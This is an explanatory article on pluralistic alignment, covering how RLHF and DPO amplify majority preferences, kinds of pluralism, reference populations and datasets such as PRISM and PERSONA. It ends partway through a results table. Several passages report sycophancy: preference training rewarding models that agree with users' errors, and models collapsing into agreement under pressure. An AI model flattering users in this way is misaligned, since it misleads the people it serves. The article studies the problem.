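# Benchmarks and fine-tuning for aligning language models with the values of different groups

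## How preference training averages away disagreement

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of writing. They then train it further on examples and human judgments, so that it answers questions in a way people approve of. This produces a post-trained model, the kind behind public chatbots. People approve of different answers, but developers usually pool their judgments into one preference. Pluralistic alignment is research that makes human disagreement part of the target in both training and evaluation. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, argues that most earlier work treated preferences as monolithic, although they vary between societies, between groups and even within one person.

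In this literature, a value is usually a general conviction about what is good or important, such as that the state should look after the poor. A preference is narrower, a ranking of one option above another. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they rely on two kinds of record, one of which is the survey, with a fixed question and fixed options. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. The result is a distribution of opinion in an identifiable population.

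The other record is a person's choice between two chatbot answers to the same prompt, which reflects more than the person's opinions. Someone may pick an answer they disagree with because it is clearer, or because the other one contains a mistake. They may also be following instructions. OpenAI told the paid labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to infer what the user wanted and to judge answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Choices made under those instructions only loosely reflect what the labelers themselves believe about wages or taxes.

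### Demonstrations and preference pairs

InstructGPT is long obsolete, but its training recipe is still the easiest to learn from. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and OpenAI adjusted the model's weights to make those answers more probable. This step used the same next-word training as the base model, but on a much smaller and better set of texts (about 13,000 prompts).

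Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, where a pair is two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a person chose. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI discarded pairs in which the answers were tied.

Some disagreement disappears during labeling, before any training. About 40 contractors labeled the comparisons, but to save money, most comparisons went to just one contractor each, so the data seldom show whether another would have chosen differently. Where Ouyang and colleagues checked, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The company had also selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers' rankings. That screening may matter less than it seems to, since a second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed among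 themselves slightly more often, at 77%. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add that the field treats annotators' judgments as "human preferences", while others, such as project managers and clients, often decide which values take priority.

### From choices to scores

To train on these choices, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, the reward, and makes the chance that a person chooses A over B depend on the gap between the two scores:

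P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and if A's score is 2 higher, about 88% choose A. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability of choosing A.

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a single score for any prompt and answer. They train it to minimize −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the preference pairs, where r is the score. This pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down until the predicted chances that each answer is preferred fit the data.

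Suppose a hundred people compare two answers to the question of whether a city should close its center to cars. Of these, 60 choose answer A, which is in favor, and 40 choose answer B, which is against. If g is A's score minus B's, the total loss is −60 ln σ(g) − 40 ln σ(−g). This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

A score gap of 0.405 can be converted back into a 60% preference for A, but the reason for the split can't be recovered. Sixty convinced supporters of A and forty convinced opponents produce the same gap as a hundred nearly indifferent people who each choose A six times in ten. Careless labeling can also produce it. Near-indifference and careless labeling are both common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of preference training to text, reported significant disagreement even between labelers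 who understood the task alike and tried to be consistent.

### From scores to behavior

The last step of the recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximize is

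average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the model π gives. It is zero when π and π₀ are identical. β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on texts like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

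This problem has an exact solution. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). For two answers it is easier to work with odds:

new odds of A to B = starting odds × e^(g/β)

In the example g is ln 1.5, so e^(g/β) is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. Take a starting model that gives A and B equally often, and set β to 0.1. The new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. **A 60/40 split in opinion has become a 98/2 split in output.**

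A value of 0.1 is typical. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range between 0.01 and 0.1, and InstructGPT used 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. The table uses the formula to show how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer for several splits, assuming a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer.

| Split in opinion | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
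|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Researchers describe the cause differently. Slocum and colleagues blame the drift penalty, as do Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes. The algebra seems to support the second description. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the optimal model gives the top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 people in 100 prefer it. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model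 must follow its starting point, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also gets more of the starting model's own leanings.

Those leanings affect the result. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 takes it to about 87%. From 1% it reaches only 37%, so the majority's answer is still the less common one, and from 0.01% it stays below 1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that the shift is close to zero when the starting model is already confident. Xiao and colleagues point out that the trained model's answers match the split of opinion exactly only if β is 1 and the starting model favors neither answer, and they doubt that real models start anywhere near even. When they drew random pairs of answers from two small models, one answer was very often far more probable than the other, possibly because the probability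 of a text shrinks with its length. This is weaker evidence about opinions than about texts, since thousands of different wordings can express the same view.

All these figures describe an optimum that real training does not reach, but experiments show an effect in the same direction. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and asked it for a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor. It kept giving the doctor the same name. Sorensen finds that current instruction-tuning methods make models worse at matching the spread of human answers. Base models match it better but follow instructions poorly, so skipping post-training does not solve the problem.

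### DPO and LoRA

RLHF is laborious, because it involves a separate reward model and constant sampling from the model in training. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without either. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around: if the optimal model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the optimal model. The reward of an answer equals β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the two models:

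loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

Here w is the answer the person chose and l is the one they rejected. Each training step raises the probability of w relative to l, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better.

It does not help the minority. When 60 pairs favor one response and 40 favor the other, the loss is smallest where β times the log of the odds equals ln 1.5, which at β = 0.1 gives the same 58-to-1 odds. If only one person has labeled the pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the odds grow. Only the length of the training and the need to fit other prompts with the same weights limit the odds. InstructGPT's comparisons normally had a single label.

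Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets either method train a model with less memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the model's original weights and trains a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in OpenAI's GPT-3, a correction of rank 4 has 98,304 entries, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. On the whole of GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The correction took 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions sharing one copy of the original weights fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. A project with a modest budget could therefore keep a separate version for each of many groups. However, LoRA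 does not change the loss, so a correction trained on pooled pairs is still trained toward the same lopsided output.

### When 98 to 2 is the right answer

Suppose the question had been which city is the capital of Australia, and 60 people chose Canberra and 40 chose Sydney. A model should not then answer Sydney 40% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues argue similarly that a model should learn about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Exaggerating the majority helps here because it reduces error. If a hundred people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and suspect that noisy labels are one reason their own, more proportional training lost quality when they pushed it too far.

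The gain depends on the majority being right. If 60 people share the mistake, then by the same arithmetic the model repeats it 98% of the time. Favoring flattery is one such mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that training reduces a model's tendency to agree with users' errors only if answers that correct the user earn higher rewards than answers that agree, both on average and among the top-scoring answers.

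On the car-free city center, though, the 40 opponents have not made a mistake that the other 60 could correct. They may own shops there or be unable to walk far. Always giving the majority's answer is still defensible. A model that always gives A pleases 60 people in 100, whereas a model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52 on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). If the aim is the highest average approval, RLHF works. I think the better reply is that the same people may be outvoted on one question after another. Average approval does not show that they almost never get an answer they would have chosen, and a widely used model repeats this in every conversation. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects them disproportionately.

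No single value of β works for both the question about Australia's capital and the one about a car-free city center. Annotators split 60 to 40 on each, which gives a reward gap of ln 1.5. At β = 0.1, the model therefore gives the majority answer 98% of the time on both questions. Raising β to 1 restores the 60/40 split on the city center, but it also makes the model name Sydney as the capital 40% of the time. To treat the questions differently, a developer needs to know who chose what and whether each question has a correct answer, and pooled preference pairs don't include that information. She also has to decide how the model should represent the minority view. It could mention that view in every answer, argue for it on request, or give it in 40% of its answers.

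## Deciding which kind of agreement to seek, and with whom

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three kinds of pluralism that a model can have, and later surveys use its terms. A model has Overton pluralism if its response includes every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if its answers faithfully reflect a perspective, group or value that someone has told it to represent. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

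Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one answer | Whether the answer covers the positions that people support |
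| Steerable | Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, argues from that priority | Whether the answer follows the priority |
| Distributional | Asked many times, gives the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | How far its shares are from people's shares |

Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can satisfy every definition of agreement at once, because a model that always presents three positions cannot also give just one position half the time. They match each kind of agreement to different uses.

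### Advice, community tools and opinion simulation

Overton pluralism suits advice. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects users' judgments. A resident who hasn't decided how to vote on car-free streets is probably better off with an overview of the positions than with whichever one the model happens to give.

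The difficulty is deciding which positions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if significant parts of the population would agree with it, or if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive. Taken literally, this would make "Sydney" a reasonable answer to what the capital of Australia is if 40% of people believed it, so a developer first has to set aside questions with a verifiable answer. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) defines reasonable answers as those that the majority of the population would agree on. That seems too strict. In the paper's example, 80% of a country opposes a drastic cut in immigration and 20% supports it, and a majority rule would drop the supporters' position from the overview.

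A loose rule has the opposite problem, false balance, because it gives a fringe view as much room as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model state how much support each position has, although 2024 models struggled to do this.

Steerable pluralism suits a tool for one community. For example, a disability organization could run a planning assistant that always puts access first. This only works if earlier training has left the model flexible enough. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model pushed too hard toward one outlook becomes useless to people who do not share it. They also warn that broad labels can encourage stereotypes. Telling a model to "answer as a disabled person" does not specify a view the way "put access first" does, because millions of disabled people disagree about streets and many other things.

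Opinion simulation calls for distributional pluralism. A researcher who tries out a questionnaire on a model before paying for real respondents gets useful results only if the model's answers vary as people's do. The same behavior makes for poor advice, because a resident who asks once gets one position. One resident in five would get only the case for keeping current access, with no sign that most people disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns of a related problem in products, where varied output can still reach users as a single voice unless designers build an interface that keeps the voices distinct.

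### The reference population

The 50/30/20 split has to come from a particular reference population, the people whose judgments define success, such as the adults of one country or one age group within it. Sorensen and colleagues asked who that population should be for a general model like ChatGPT, but left the question open.

Surveys usually allow several choices of reference population, and a formula connects them. Let P(y | x) be the share of a population that gives answer y to question x, let P(y | x, g) be the share within group g, and let w(g) be the fraction of the population that belongs to g. Then

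P(y | x) = Σ w(g) × P(y | x, g), summed over all the groups

The population's distribution is the weighted sum of its groups' distributions, provided the groups cover everyone and do not overlap. Age bands meet these conditions, but drivers, parents and shop owners do not, because one person can be all three.

The formula also shows how a model can match a population overall while misrepresenting each group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size and a question with two options. Option A is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of the other. When told which group to answer for, the model swaps the two figures, but its average across the groups is still 50%, the same as the population's.

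| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For group 1 it is (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) / 2 = 0.6. For the whole population, the people's answers and the model's answers both average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the distance is 0. A model that ignored the groups and answered 50/50 for everyone would also score 0 overall, but its distance from each group would be only 0.3. Naming the groups therefore doubles the model's distance from each group, from 0.3 to 0.6, without changing the overall score.

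Errors that cancel exactly must be rare in practice. But the total can hide a large error for a small group even when errors don't cancel. Suppose group 1 is 90% of the population, and the model matches its answers but gives the same answers for group 2. Across the whole population, people then choose A 74% of the time and the model 80%. The overall distance of 0.06 looks good, but the distance for group 2 is still 0.6.

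Dividing the population further would expose more such errors, until the groups had too few people to say much about. A survey of 1,000 people split by six age bands, two genders and five religions has 60 groups, averaging about 17 people each. Wu and Bodhwani accept finer groups only where the data can support a separate estimate.

### What researchers have tested so far

To see which combinations researchers have studied, Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 both pursued one of the three kinds of pluralism and named a human population to measure it against. Some of the 29 fit more than one combination, so there are 38 assignments of works to combinations.

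| | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

These counts depend on the coding rules, and no second coder checked them. A study that samples people from a single country counts as "whole population" unless it compares countries or tells the model which country to answer for. One of the four Overton assignments is doubtful because that work's authors call their goal distributional. The empty steerable cell may mean little, because people rarely steer a model toward "everyone".

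The two empty Overton cells matter more. Wu and Bodhwani found no work that checks whether a model's overview includes the views that a named country or subgroup considers reasonable. An overview of the car-free debate could therefore satisfy residents in general but omit an argument that most older residents take seriously, and no existing Overton test would reveal the omission. Wu and Bodhwani propose building a benchmark by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting candidate views from each, and recording which views each group finds relevant or defensible. A model would get credit for a view only if members of the group support it, not if people merely associate it with the group.

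### Groups, individuals or communities

Studying groups is partly a practical choice, because surveys already report answers by country, age and gender, and comparing these answers shows which groups a model serves badly. Differences between groups can also be large enough to affect training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that men rated model responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

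Men and women can still overlap a great deal despite an average difference of that kind, and this is the main objection to using groups. In the earlier example of two equal groups, half of the population gets the answer it prefers if everyone gets the same one. Giving each group its own majority's answer raises that share to 80%. The other 20% hold the minority view within their group, so group labels can't identify them. Wu and Bodhwani defend using demographic labels to define and audit a population, but reject using them to infer what a member must think.

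Modeling individuals would reach those people. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" in which a separate function predicts each person's ratings and a stated rule combines them. They concede that precise estimates for each juror may take a lot of data. When there is too little, they suggest grouping jurors by a characteristic such as nationality, so the jury often ends up representing groups instead of individuals.

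Researchers also disagree about whether fitting a model to one person counts as pluralism. Ziems and colleagues count personalization as steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the target. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. Some evidence supports Wu and Bodhwani. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) broke free-form answers from crowds into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the model could see the user's own belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports a similar failure in two leading models under prompts that pressed them to agree, and concludes that pluralism across a population can collapse within one person's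 conversation. For example, if a model repeats each resident's own opinion of car-free streets back to her, its responses across the city include every opinion, but each resident sees only her own.

Comparing a model's answers with survey responses cannot detect this. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want studies that test whether people using these systems can find other views, steer the model predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. For such studies, they cite *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research*, by Poole-Dayan, Fisher and colleagues (July 2026).

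Communities are a third candidate. People choose to join an online forum or a congregation, so membership may reveal more about their norms than their age does, and many communities cross national borders. But because members choose to join, a community is a poor sample of any larger population. Memberships also overlap and are rarely recorded in a census, so the weights in the formula above are unavailable. The missing weights hardly matter for a tool that a community runs for itself.

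Much the same is true of organizations, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats as targets for steerable pluralism. In one domain, models that scored very differently on following an organization's decision process were about equally accurate in their final decisions. An organization that checked only the decisions could not have known which model shared its priorities.

For a model that the general public uses, groups still seem the best unit for checking results, because only groups have both known shares of the population and enough data. They are a much weaker basis for deciding what to tell a particular user, because even a few of her earlier answers, or a short written profile of her values, may be more informative than her demographics.

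### Describing opinion and acting on it

Suppose 60% of residents want to close the city center to cars with no exemption for disabled drivers. A model that simulates local opinion should reproduce that 60%, but one that helps the city draft its plan needs a further reason to recommend the policy, because the survey shows only how many people want it.

Wu and Bodhwani separate the two tasks in this way, and note that systems that act on opinion can reasonably differ. A tool for public deliberation might give neglected arguments more space than their share of supporters, while a policy aimed at fairness might put the worst-served group first. Even treating positions equally requires choosing how to divide them. If a model gives each of the three positions on car-free streets the same weight, splitting "expand with exemptions" into one position for disabled drivers and another for deliveries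 raises their combined share from a third to a half, even though no resident has changed her mind.

Research papers often blur this distinction. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of work on language technology, finds that papers more often treat values and morals as targets for a model to match than as norms that bear on the whole design. *Position* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives a minimum set of commitments priority over representation, while acknowledging that this rules out many preferences people hold. A developer can accept such a minimum and still measure opinion accurately by counting the views it refuses to act on.

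Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately changing it. They also want them to report, with every result, the kind of pluralism, the people and how the researchers sampled them, the source of the judgments and candidate responses, the method of getting answers from the model, and the metric. Under that standard, a developer who claims that a model "reflects residents' views" on car-free streets would have to say, for example, that its answers came within a stated distance of the shares in a random sample of the city's adults, and give the distance and number of people for each age group.

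## Collecting judgments from people who differ

Anyone who claims that a model reflects the views of a city's residents needs a record of those views. Researchers get one by running surveys, asking people to rate chatbot answers, counting a community's votes, or having a language model simulate people's responses. A survey shows how many people hold a view but not which chatbot answer they would choose. Ratings record that preference, but they usually don't show how common a view is among the residents.

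### Surveys and community votes

National surveys are strongest in how they select respondents. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, picks its panelists at random from postal addresses and does not accept volunteers. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 9,750 of the 11,184 panelists sampled responded (87%), and the margin of sampling error was 1.4 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The margin of error does not account for any difference in opinion between people who join panels and people who don't.

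The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. Its joint data with the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's notice of *new dataset versions*. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two dimensions of values from such answers, and researchers now often use them. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on these two dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel report that the dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation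 between countries on ten survey indicators. That figure concerns national averages, and people within a country can differ as much as countries do.

None of these questions mention a chatbot. A woman who tells an interviewer that God is very important in her life may not want God mentioned in a chatbot's answer about public speaking. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) object that nobody knows how general attitudes translate into preferences for particular responses.

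Community votes address more directly how a model should behave. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public chose principles for a model to follow. Such a vote shows which principles have broad support, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the majority's principles then govern the model even for users who reject them. Online votes are cheaper to collect. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds answer options from Reddit comments of high, middling and low popularity, though a comment's score does not show who voted.

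### PRISM

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, has collected more preferences than any other public source. According to *PEARL* (2026), its votes are anonymous and have no lasting user IDs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that nearly every vote concerns a different prompt. The votes can rank models, but they can't show whether two people disagree about the same answers.

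Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who made each choice in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including US and UK samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant first filled in a profile with demographic details, experience with language models, a description of their own values and the instructions they would give an AI. They also rated how important various qualities in a model were to them. Most agreed that factual and fluent answers were important. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should fit their values, rating this 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

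Participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message. In total, participants rated 68,371 answers from 21 models.

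A slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a preference pair does not, but one person's 70 may be another's 50. *PEARL* finds that PRISM users' average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points and treats this spread as disagreement, but some of it may only reflect that some people rate more generously than others.

Background had some effect on what people discussed. Kirk and colleagues tested how well age, gender, region and other traits predicted each topic, and 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants brought up elections and travel more often. But people with different backgrounds also asked the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Differences in preference persisted even when the question was the same.

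The models' rankings also depended on who rated them. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven in Asia. These shifts matter little now because the models are obsolete and samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Kirk and colleagues also ran a simulation in the same study that is more relevant today. They let different groups pick one model for everyone and measured how satisfied the rest would be. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening answers. When 100 white participants chose instead of a representative 100, the sample as a whole tended to be more satisfied, but non-white participants tended to be less satisfied.

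### Repeated choices and synthetic people

One rating cannot show whether a person would choose the same way again. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. A person who picks the answer she really prefers 80% of the time would repeat her choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with identical preferences would also agree with each other only 68% of the time, so someone who collects one rating from each could mistake their inconsistency for a difference in values.

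Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, followed the same people over a series of choices. They logged 44,226 decisions by 8,167 Xbox users, who played six AI-generated stories and chose what should happen next, usually from four options. Each decision was new, so the data test whether a player's taste carries over from one choice to another and not whether she would repeat a choice. It seems to carry over a little. These are the shares of later choices that several methods predicted correctly:

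| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Learning from patterns across users' choices | 37.7% |
| Always guessing the most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5, given the player's history | 34.2% |
| Guessing at random | 25.4% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the top method's lead as evidence of personal taste. That evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, and guessing the popular choice did better among people who played at least two games. Users made only 5.4 choices each on average, which may be too few to learn anyone's taste. The players were also English-speaking gamers choosing entertainment, and preferring a fight to a negotiation in a story may reveal little about a person's values. *Rushes* adds a record of unpaid people choosing for their own enjoyment, including the options they rejected and the order of their choices.

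Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used simulated people instead of human respondents in *PERSONA*. They built 1,586 synthetic Americans from census records, added personality traits, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. GPT-4 then answered prompts from PRISM without seeing any persona, and rewrote its answers to suit each one. The dataset records each persona as preferring the rewrite to the original, with 200 such pairs per persona and 317,200 in total. The advantage is that researchers can test a new method's answers on the same 1,586 personas, whereas PRISM's participants finished their work in 2023.

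The check on realism was limited because it compared GPT-4 with people playing the personas, not with real people who fit the descriptions. Eighty people each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers, and GPT-4's choices matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of mostly 0.6 to 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.7 means agreement on 85% of choices. This agreement shows that GPT-4 imitates the personas much as people do, possibly with the same stereotypes.

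Later persona studies often leave the population vague. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 of them and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", while only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness. Even *Persona Generators* (2026), which proposes a way to produce more varied personas, recommends using them alongside human participants, not instead of them. Personas seem most useful for finding faults in a training method before paying people to test it.

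### What 21 models left out

People can choose only from the answers they are shown, so Zhang and colleagues ran a survey to find out what those answers were missing. Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity hacks or for help talking to one's mother. Every prompt came with four answers in the local language, though half of the participants in India used English. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. For 70% of the prompts, the value dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's.

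A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Someone who made two secular-rational choices, one balanced and one traditional would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625 on that dimension. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each response fell on.

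People's scores spread widely in every country, with many near the middle. The models' English answers clustered at the secular-rational, self-expression end. Zhang and colleagues counted only 41% of people as matched by these answers, meaning that they scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models' answers in Hindi moved toward traditional and survival values.

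The 41% figure should be read with caution because it excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. Many people evidently liked the kind of answer that models already give, for its values or its writing. Each American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so the exclusion leaves an average of five or six choices per person, or two or three per dimension. With so few choices, some of the spread in people's scores must be chance. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The finding that the models clustered is more secure than the percentage because it does not depend on the human scores.

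Countries differed less than the World Values Survey suggests. On these everyday prompts, the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although people within each country varied a great deal. A developer who gave all Indians traditional answers and all French people secular ones would therefore have misjudged both groups.

### Why independent answers hide preferences

Preference datasets normally get their candidate responses by independently sampling one model several times, or several models. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious annotator has to pick the kindest or clearest of them. The data then omit the preference that mattered most to her, and no training method can recover it.

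How often this happens depends on how rare the missing answer is. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

Zhang and colleagues found at least one traditional answer in only 15% of sets of four answers, averaged across models. If all prompts behaved alike, each answer would have about a 4% chance of being traditional, and a collector would need 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of getting at least one, which is more than people would want to read. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably help either, because different words can express the same values.

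Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. The simplest version asks the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one starts. The model writes all four together, so it can make each differ from those before it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", its four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one answer suggested trying the task for five minutes, and another defended slowing down.

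With this prompt, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt names neither value.

To test whether better candidates improve training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o play an annotator who always prefers one of the four values. It chose among answers to PRISM's prompts, and they trained two Llama models on its choices in four ways:

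- Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the preferred answers.
- DPO, applied after SFT, also uses the rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also applied after SFT, is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

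The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no change. The table gives win rates for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In each cell, the first figure comes from PRISM's original answers by 21 models and the second from negatively correlated answers by one model.

| Method | Secular-rational | Traditional | Self-expression | Survival |
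|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% → 56% | 52% → 59% | 56% → 86% | 52% → 53% |
| SFT | 51% → 55% | 54% → 71% | 54% → 70% | 60% → 78% |
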